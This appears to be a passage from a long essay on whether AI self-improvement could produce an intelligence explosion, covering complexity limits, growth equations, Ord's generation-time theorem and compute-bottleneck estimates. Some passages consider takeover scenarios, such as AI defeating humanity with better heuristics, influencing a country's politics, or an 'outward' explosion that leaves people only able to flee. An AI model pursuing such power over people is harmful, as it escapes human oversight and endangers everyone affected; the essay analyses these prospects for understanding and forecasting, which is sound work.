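A theorem about 3-SAT supports him. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on switches. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. Setting every switch by tossing a coin meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger fraction in the worst case, even when some setting meets every condition.

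Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had made similar points in 2015 and quotes them in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He argued that some problems are unsolvable at any level of intelligence, and that others, such as draughts, already have a perfect solution. If P and NP differ, he added, certain problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and better approximations will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence.

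The argument counts most against an intelligence explosion if designing AI is itself one of the hard problems. The writer Ramez Naam gives an example in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only about 1.4 (the square root of 2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself.

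Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the reasoning behind such claims roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse.
2. Nobody can solve more than small examples of these tasks.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger examples than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger examples brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

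If all five premises were true, even very capable AI would change little. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows, but considers each premise doubtful or false.

### Typical cases and approximate answers

NP-hardness describes the hardest examples of a problem, but most examples people need to solve are easier. Engineers routinely use 3-SAT programs to check software and plan operations. In one case Gwern cites, a planning program handled nearly 20 million switches and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds without undoing a single choice. Trying every combination would have taken a number of steps about six million digits long.

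Many tasks also don't need a perfect answer. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June, according to Eurasia Review, other researchers had shown that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a difference of less than 0.01 per cent. Proving that no shorter route existed took them until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of computation on a single machine. A delivery company could have used the route as soon as Helsgaun found it. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1.9 million cities around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length.

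These examples also count against Yampolskiy's claim that better approximations must come from hardware. Helsgaun designs search methods for this problem, and a better method finds shorter routes on the same machine. An AI that invented better heuristics would gain in the same way. It could also sometimes avoid the hard problem, just as a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines its owner paints on the floor.

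The assumptions behind a limit can also turn out to be wrong. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes less than exponential but more than polynomial time, so the result does not settle whether P equals NP. Both companies checked their proofs in Lean. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, were helping to organise an independent review.

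Even if the proofs hold, they won't make computers more useful soon. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 switches. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write such a problem down. Complexity theory describes how the computation required grows as problems become arbitrarily large. It leaves out the fixed factors that often decide which of two programs is faster at realistic sizes, and good code or specialised chips can improve those factors by orders of magnitude.

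In his 2017 reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy argues that an AI does not have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This argument succeeds, because people can't solve undecidable problems in general either. His suggestion that quantum computers or hypercomputers might escape the limits of complexity is weaker. The best general method of quantum search reduces 2^N steps to roughly 2^(N/2), so a millionfold increase in speed would let a machine handle 40 more elements instead of 20. Nobody knows how to build a hypercomputer, a machine that could solve undecidable problems, and Hutter thinks modern physics poses severe barriers to building one.

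### How much a small advantage is worth

Computational complexity limits brains as well as machines. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect heuristics that were better than ours, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

Computers beat the best human players at chess and Go, even though both games, on boards of unlimited size, are at least as hard as any NP problem. In 2016, the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had peaked at 2882. Under the rating formula, that gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If no games were drawn, Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

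Smaller advantages also compound, but over more rounds. A player who wins 55 per cent of single games would win about 84 per cent of 101-game matches and more than 99.9 per cent of 1,001-game matches, assuming that the games are independent and the weaker player never learns. In business or politics, rivals can copy a better method, and one lucky event can outweigh many small gains. Gwern's examples show that a small advantage can become decisive, but not that it usually will.

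Gwern replies to Naam that an AI can always produce a successor at 100 per cent of its own level by copying itself. Naam's model also holds the AI's resources fixed, but its owners could buy more computers if each improvement needed more computation than the last. As a rough comparison, a human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat's. Each extra neuron may well have added less than the one before, but humans still came to control the planet.

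Humans did this in large numbers, using knowledge built up over generations, so the comparison does not show what one large brain could do. But it supports the earlier point that many copies of a human-level AI could be powerful together.

None of this establishes that an explosion will happen. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in capability. Genewein and colleagues treat this as a real possibility. Walsh's narrower claim against runaway growth may therefore be right, even if AI eventually far surpasses people. As he admits, his claim also depends on how one measures intelligence, since exponential growth on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one.

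Walsh also warned that improvements might shrink too fast for capability ever to double, as in the example given with Good's argument. Yampolskiy answered with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms keep shrinking while the total grows without limit. The example is correct but offers little support for an explosion, because the total passes 10 only after 12,367 terms and 20 only after about 272 million.

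The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) called Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive", which is a fair judgment of the complexity argument. Yampolskiy thought Walsh's strongest argument was a different one, that a system can become very good at a task without becoming better at improving itself. Walsh pointed out that deep learning had not improved its own algorithms. Yampolskiy replied that a system superior to humans at everything would also be superior at AI research. That is true by definition, but it does not show how much improvement remains to be found.

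### Limits that more intelligence would not remove

The objections based on typical cases and approximate answers fail for encryption. Cipher designers choose problems that seem hard in almost every case, and an almost correct key is usually worthless. A very intelligent AI might therefore be unable to break a good cipher by calculation, but it would still have other ways to read the message. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used, such as intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs and exploiting flaws in software.

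Chaotic systems set a different limit, because small errors in measuring their starting conditions grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by 20 doublings, or 40 days. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere, where errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. An AI with unlimited time to think would face the same limit, because it would still lack precise information about the starting conditions.

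An agent may be able to control a system that it cannot predict. Gwern cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture by John von Neumann, who hoped that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Small pushes have large effects on a chaotic system, so controlling it need not take much energy. But the controller has to keep measuring and correcting the system, and nobody has managed this with the weather. An AI might be unable to forecast a country's politics ten years ahead but still influence them by responding to events faster than anyone else.

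Complexity theory can also limit how efficient particular parts of AI software can become. Neural networks spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes about N³ steps for two N-by-N grids. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed a method that takes about N^2.25 steps and a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). For two 10,000-by-10,000 grids, this would cut the number of steps by a factor of a thousand, though overheads could cancel the gain on real machines. If the proof is correct, it limits how much faster matrix multiplication can become, but a better AI design might still need fewer multiplications.

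The same report describes proofs by both companies that no polynomial-sized calculation using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's statement that no human mathematician had checked its proof. Such a result would confirm that some problems believed to be hard are in fact hard, but it would not show that an AI needs to solve them.

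### Thinking faster and thinking better

Walsh objects that faster hardware would not by itself produce greater intelligence, because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Hutter examines this distinction in more detail, separating a "speed explosion", in which the computing power available to AI increases rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, which also requires better decisions.

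If an agent and its whole environment speed up by the same factor, nothing changes from the agent's point of view. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between observations, so its decisions should improve. But it also receives less new information for each hour of its own thought, and may eventually have drawn every useful conclusion from what it knows. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information but has less time to consider it.

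Whether extra speed helps also depends on the program. Some search programs find the best answer if they run long enough, but most learning programs level off below the best possible performance in realistic situations, however much computing power they have.

Hutter then asks who would notice an explosion. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world on ever faster computers. If the whole simulation speeds up evenly, the minds inside notice only that the outside world appears to slow down. If its operators use the extra computing power to add more minds, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, but Hutter sees no clear link between a group's size and the quality of its decisions.

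People outside the simulation would see something different. In an "inward" explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an increasingly efficient computer. Outsiders could record the activity and replay it slowly, but they would fall further behind and eventually understand nothing, because perfectly compressed messages look like random noise to anyone who cannot decode them. In an "outward" explosion, computers take up more and more matter, and outsiders would have to compete with superior minds for resources. Hutter expects they could only flee, and perhaps not for long.

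He concludes that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone experiencing it as one, and wonders in what sense it would then have occurred. This matters less for safety than it may seem, because people can test the results of reasoning they can't follow, much as a computer can check a proof of 17.4 million lines that no one could read in full. They would also certainly notice an outward explosion, whether or not they understood the minds behind it.

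### What a maximum score means

Some measures of intelligence have a maximum. Shane Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a number between zero and one:

Υ = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from zero to one. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An idealised agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real agents can only approach its score.

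Hutter observes that this maximum seems at first to rule out an intelligence explosion, but the choice of scale matters. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to the perfect score of 1. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same progress accelerates to infinity as the program becomes perfect. Hutter finds the original scale more natural and doubts that this would be a real explosion. However, the program plays the same chess whichever scale is used, so neither number is enough to determine how much it has improved.

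The number is also a poor measure of one agent's power over another. In chess, a player's expected score can never exceed 100 per cent. A player who scores 94 per cent against an opponent is about 480 rating points stronger, while one who scores 99.9 per cent is about 1,200 points stronger. The scores differ by less than six percentage points, but the second player almost never loses. Hutter similarly suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference on the scale could decide which one survives or holds power.

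A limit on performance protects weaker agents only if they can reach it too. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligent player has no advantage over a careful child, because both can play perfectly and draw every game. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but people are too far from playing it for its existence to help them against a computer. In science, strategy or persuasion, the protection therefore depends on how far people are below the best that a machine could achieve.

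### Stalling below the limit

An explosion could also end well before it reached any ceiling on intelligence. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network might be much less capable than the best system of any kind that used the same computing power. The first self-improving AI might also have flaws that its successors inherit. If so, explosions with different starting points could end at different levels, and the result might not be perfectly rational.

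*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a recent argument of this type about language models that train only on their own output. Suppose, for example, that one in every thousand texts from a model contains a rare idea. If developers train the next model on 1,000 of the model's texts, there is a 37 per cent chance that none contains the idea. Once it has disappeared, later models that learn only from one another are unlikely to recover it. Over many rounds, the models lose variety and degenerate.

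The paper limits this conclusion to closed loops. It says systems with an external source of information should behave differently. AI systems that do research can get such information by running programs, measuring results and checking proofs, and can then keep only what works. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything one can definitely test, including work on making AI better. Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one, but testing a new way to train AI may require a large and expensive experiment.

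## Whether the time each improvement takes rules out runaway growth

Training a new AI model, testing it and building the chips it runs on all take time. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, AI capability cannot become infinite by any particular date. It could still grow very quickly, depending on how long the rounds last and how much each one adds.

### The growth equation

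Many models of an intelligence explosion use the same equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. Doubling A doubles the rate of progress if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1. The table shows the effect of r when A starts at 1, k is 1 and time is in years.

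| r | Type of growth | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 999 years | 999,999 years |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 61 years | 1,998 years |
| 1 | exponential | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 2 | singular | 0.999 years | 0.999999 years |

In the last row, A equals 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year. Every value of r above 1 eventually makes A infinite, but with r = 1.01 it would take 100 years.

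Ord shows how r could exceed 1 by adapting a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ describes how well research divides among many people. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A doubles the time the same researchers need for the next one per cent improvement. With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, A cannot keep growing even exponentially. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because the population had grown too.

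AI could change this, because better software can supply more researchers:

1. Let A be the computational efficiency of AI systems that do research as well as people, and let C be the computing power available to them.
2. Doubling their efficiency allows twice as many to run on the same chips, so L = CA.
3. Putting this into Jones's equation gives dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).
4. If C stays constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β.

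Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which raises its output by a factor of 2^λ, while the next one per cent improvement becomes 2^β times harder. Growth is therefore singular whenever λ exceeds β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses r for λ/β. This ratio also exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so both definitions of r give the same condition for accelerating growth.

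Growth can also accelerate forever without becoming infinite. Gaining one more unit of A takes roughly 1 divided by the current rate of progress. These times add up to a finite total if the rate is A² (about 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), but not if it is A (about 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on). Ord points out that some equations fall between these two. When dA/dt = A log A, growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but A remains finite at every finite time. This could happen if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

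### Infinity in four years

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made one of the earliest calculations of this type. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems work to make computers faster, and they run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 4 years, after which speed would be infinite.

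Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more detailed model that includes spending. Computing costs halve every four years when the research community is the size of the human one, and proportionally faster as AI systems enlarge it. If one year's budget at the starting price buys AI equal to the whole community, the equations reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the budget they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the time less than five times as long.

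Solomonoff wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations have stopped being valid, so he did not expect anything to become infinite. He identified the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. But he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years. He compared the effect to getting a century of advances, including relativity, aeroplanes, lasers and large computers, in a single year.

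The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed does not have to double each time for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Suppose the first generation of machines takes one year to design its successor. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the design times are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their total grows without limit. Yampolskiy used this second series against Walsh, but here the terms are times instead of gains, so the unlimited total prevents singular growth.

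Solomonoff's example reaches infinity only because its later doublings take almost no time. The 33rd doubling would have to take about 15 milliseconds, including the design and manufacture of new chips. Ord notes that faster chips have also required more and more researchers and money, which the example leaves out.

### Ord's theorem

Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one round of AI improving AI takes. He compares the process to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the feedback gets louder in steps of that length. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe them well enough, but a round of AI research may last months or years.

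Whether improvement is continuous or comes in yearly steps matters when growth is very fast. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite after one year. If A instead rises by A² once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and passes 10^13 in the sixth year, but it is always finite. Its doubling time still shrinks, from 12 months in the first year to about 7.6 in the second and 4.3 in the third, so a doubling time that falls towards zero doesn't show that A will become infinite in a finite time.

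Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. When improvement happens in rounds, A becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite number. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, because infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time.
- The gains add up to infinity. They can shrink from one round to the next, provided that their total has no limit.

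The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds its starting value plus that total. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and A passes every finite level before then.

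Ord shows with two examples that meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. To put numbers on them, suppose A starts at 1 and the first round takes one year.

In one example, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, at about two years and one month, it has 620 digits. A never becomes infinite, because the total time for all the rounds, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, has no limit. In the other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is now finite, so A becomes infinite after about 100.6 years. But after 100 years it has gained only about 500, less than A gains in the third round of the first example.

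Whether a system's growth would become infinite in a finite time is therefore a poor indicator of danger. Growth that never becomes infinite could still pass every physical limit within a few years, and growth that eventually would become infinite could be slow for a century first.

### Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor

Suppose no round of improvement can take less than three months. The first four doublings in Solomonoff's example take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so computers are 16 times as fast after 3.75 years. Every later doubling takes three months, so speed grows 16-fold a year. If the ceiling is 13 orders of magnitude above the starting point, reaching it takes about 43 doublings and 13.5 years in total. That ceiling is the top of the lowered range for software given earlier.

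| Shortest possible round | Growth per year at the floor | Time to gain 13 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2-fold | 44 years |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 13.5 years |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 7 years |
| no minimum | no limit | just under 4 years |

If each doubling takes at least three months, growth can't become infinite, but it can still be very fast. Four doublings a year would match eight years of progress at the original pace. Three years at that rate would bring 24 years of progress, enough to meet Forethought's threshold for an intelligence explosion.

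How much faster progress becomes depends on the starting pace. If software efficiency already triples each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it doubles about every 7.6 months. Three-month rounds that each doubled efficiency would make progress only about two and a half times as fast. An explosion from that starting point would require shorter rounds or larger gains in each.

Larger gains are possible even if rounds never get shorter. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to a model in which an improvement enlarges the research workforce only after a fixed delay. They proved that any fixed delay, however short, prevents singular growth, but that growth still accelerates if λ exceeds β. With a three-month delay and their illustrative parameter values, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a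 system that had improved a hundredfold would reach a 10,000-fold improvement in about six months and a 100-million-fold improvement in about a year.

Without the delay, the same values lead to infinity in about 17 months. With it, solving Li and colleagues' equation step by step gives a gain of 13 orders of magnitude in four to five years. The delay therefore gives people a few more years, but growth never settles to a steady rate. The proof assumes that AI cannot also speed up research in some way that acts instantly, and Li and colleagues stress that their figures are not forecasts.

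### How short a round could become

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements to AI are much faster than others. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, improving a model's main training stage takes months, and an AI could redesign the software that lets it use tools in seconds. Ord expects such quick improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same, because the software around it is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

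For software, the longest step appears to be training. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, but they found no direct evidence on how far slow steps like this would limit an intelligence explosion. Developers could avoid some of the delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient.

The second approach could make a large difference, since making training a thousand times more efficient would let the chips that trained GPT-6 Astra repeat the run in two or three hours, as calculated earlier. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considered AI systems that keep shortening their own training. Ord agrees that this could produce singular growth if it continued forever, but he expects training times to reach a minimum. Developers might also use the savings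 to train larger models, which would keep each round as long as before.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. If each of ten experiments depends on the result of the one before, even a million researchers have to run them one at a time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that models of an intelligence explosion need another parameter for this limit. In Jones's equation, by contrast, adding enough researchers can always speed up progress, provided λ is above zero. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few per cent a year.

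Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Growth figures alone would be hard to interpret. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. Capability would then be finite at every date, although it might seem from the monthly figures to be heading for infinity.

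Li and colleagues found that even an ideal observer might recognise acceleration late. In their model without a delay, if each improvement doubles capability and the observer sees all of them, it would take about eight or nine improvements to tell accelerating progress from steady progress with a 5 per cent chance of error. By then, only about a tenth of the time originally expected before the singularity would remain. If progress came in many small steps, the observer would know much sooner.

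### Ceilings and phases

A minimum generation time limits how fast A can rise, while a ceiling limits how high it can go. Besides the limits of chips and neural networks and the inherited flaws described earlier, Ord lists several possible ceilings:

- **Knowledge:** even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn some facts.
- **Resources:** the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
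- **Training data:** the available data leave out much of what people know, especially what they cannot easily put into words.

An intelligence explosion would stop at the first limit it reached. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to turn singular growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity.

Ord considers the following sequence plausible:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
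2. AI systems take over more of the research. The generation time falls towards machine speed, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

In Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor, the accelerating phase produces only 4 of the 43 doublings, and the fast but steady phase produces the rest. Even a brief acceleration could therefore lead to very large gains. Each round in the sequence is assumed to multiply A by about the same factor. If the gains grew from round to round, as in the model with a delay, growth would keep accelerating after generation times stopped falling.

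It is also unclear when the accelerating phase would begin. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which also models delayed gains, argues that self-improvement starts to amplify itself when the whole research system crosses a stability threshold, not when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence.

Ord called an intelligence explosion unlikely but credible in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview recorded before his paper appeared. His main reason for doubt was that AI research may still need major breakthroughs, and he saw little evidence that AI systems could supply them. The generation time was not his main reason. He also said that the exact shape of the curve might not matter if AI levels off only slightly above its present level, and that doubling every week would be very different from doubling every decade.

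### What the equations measure

All these results depend on what A stands for. Progress that is exponential on one scale can be linear on another, as Walsh admitted. Whether growth is singular depends less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

In Hutter's chess example, a score becomes infinite when the program merely plays perfectly. Similarly, the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite once an AI stops making mistakes, but this means only that the AI is perfectly reliable at those tasks.

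Ord sees a similar problem with the time horizon, a popular measure from the research organisation METR. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and an AI's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task METR tests, however long they were, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

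A different limitation of the equation derived from Jones's model is that it describes a growing number of AI researchers but leaves out any increase in their intelligence, because A stands for efficiency. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that capability gains cannot sustain acceleration on their own. They raise the limit on what automated research could achieve, but only efficiency gains provide more AI workers.

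Chan and colleagues are unsure how to combine efficiency and capability in a single number. They also suggest that even a very large group of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. If so, a more capable AI could contribute far more to research than one would expect from its efficiency alone. In that case, estimates of λ and β based on efficiency would understate how quickly progress could accelerate.

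## Whether AI research would run short of chips and power

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and electricity. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, a company could multiply its research staff by running more copies, but it couldn't multiply its chips nearly as quickly. The result could be a compute bottleneck, where more or better researchers add little because they lack the computing power for experiments. Whether a bottleneck would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments and how fast the supply of chips and power grows.

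### How well researchers can replace computing power

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, an equation that gives the output from any combination of inputs. The usual choice for this problem has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is the computing power available for research, L is the number of researchers (human or artificial) and a is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher.

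Suppose K and L both start at 1, the weights are equal and compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the equation becomes F = 2/(1 + 1/L). As the number of researchers grows, 1/L approaches zero and F approaches 2, so even unlimited researchers can at most double the pace. If σ is 2, the equation becomes F = (0.5 + 0.5√L)², and 100 times as many researchers make progress about 30 times as fast.

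| Elasticity σ | 100 times the researchers | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times the pace | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on the pace of research however much labor is added. There is no ceiling if the elasticity is above 1, because labor can then substitute for compute. The ceiling applies to research effort, not AI capability, and doubling the compute doubles it.

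The equal weights are only an assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company minimises its costs, an input's weight equals its share of spending. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, the ceiling falls from 2 to 1.5 when σ is 0.5, and from 32 to about 7.6 when σ is 0.83. A modest change in the weights can therefore affect the ceiling as much as a change in the elasticity.

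### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to estimate this elasticity for AI research. They also worked out what it implies for an explosion in which software improves while the number of chips stays the same. As before, λ describes how well research divides among many workers, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find.

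- If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when λ exceeds β, the same condition as in the model without compute.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the researchers' weight must exceed β. With equal weights, this means that half of λ must exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas must become easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed team of human researchers produce an explosion without AI. An elasticity below 1 would therefore probably rule out unlimited acceleration on fixed hardware. Some models leave out the possibility that experiments would run short of compute once AI replaced human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, gives conditions for acceleration that concern only whether AI can replace human research labour.

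The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation includes estimates of staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, then compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per researcher.

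Whitfill and Wu's alternative calculation replaces the amount of compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. A result from a small model may not hold for a big one, so a realistic experiment becomes larger as companies build larger models. A FLOP became cheaper over the decade, but models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. This calculation gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

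The two calculations give opposite answers because in one the fall in chip prices lowers the price of compute, and in the other it raises the price of an experiment. Choosing between them requires knowing how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models, which the spending data do not show.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they extrapolated from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, assuming that every company in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second calculation has no real variation in the input it is meant to measure. The ratio may also be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and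 only 10 per cent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though the two sources may use different definitions of research. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but both would be biased if the true ratio changed over time.

The main estimate also depends on which years of data are used and how compute is priced. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with so much uncertainty that the true value could be below 1. A different way of pricing compute gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but it falls below the dividing line of 1, while their main result is above it. The difference may matter little in practice, because with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 gives a ceiling of about 300 times the present pace, and an explosion could go very far before reaching that.

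### Davidson's reply to the bottleneck argument

Tom Davidson had already answered an earlier version of the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital. If the two inputs are weighted equally, this implies that AI research could become at most five or six times as fast on existing chips. Estimates for other parts of the economy imply maximum speed-ups of between about 2 and 100 times.

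Davidson gives several reasons for expecting a higher elasticity in AI research:

- **Range of the data:** economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing about twofold. An explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the equation over such a range.
- **Time to adapt:** long-run estimates are closer to 1, perhaps because companies need time to invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks.
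- **Quality:** the estimates measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher to the level of a company's best would make progress six times as fast.
- **Cheaper experiments:** when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.
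- **Several routes:** researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, stop bad ones early or improve the software around a model. Progress can continue if even one of these works.

Davidson also thinks it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, so he rejects most of the economic estimates. His judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers, but it assumes much of what is in dispute. He acknowledges that someone who believes experiments are indispensable could accept a low limit on the speed-up.

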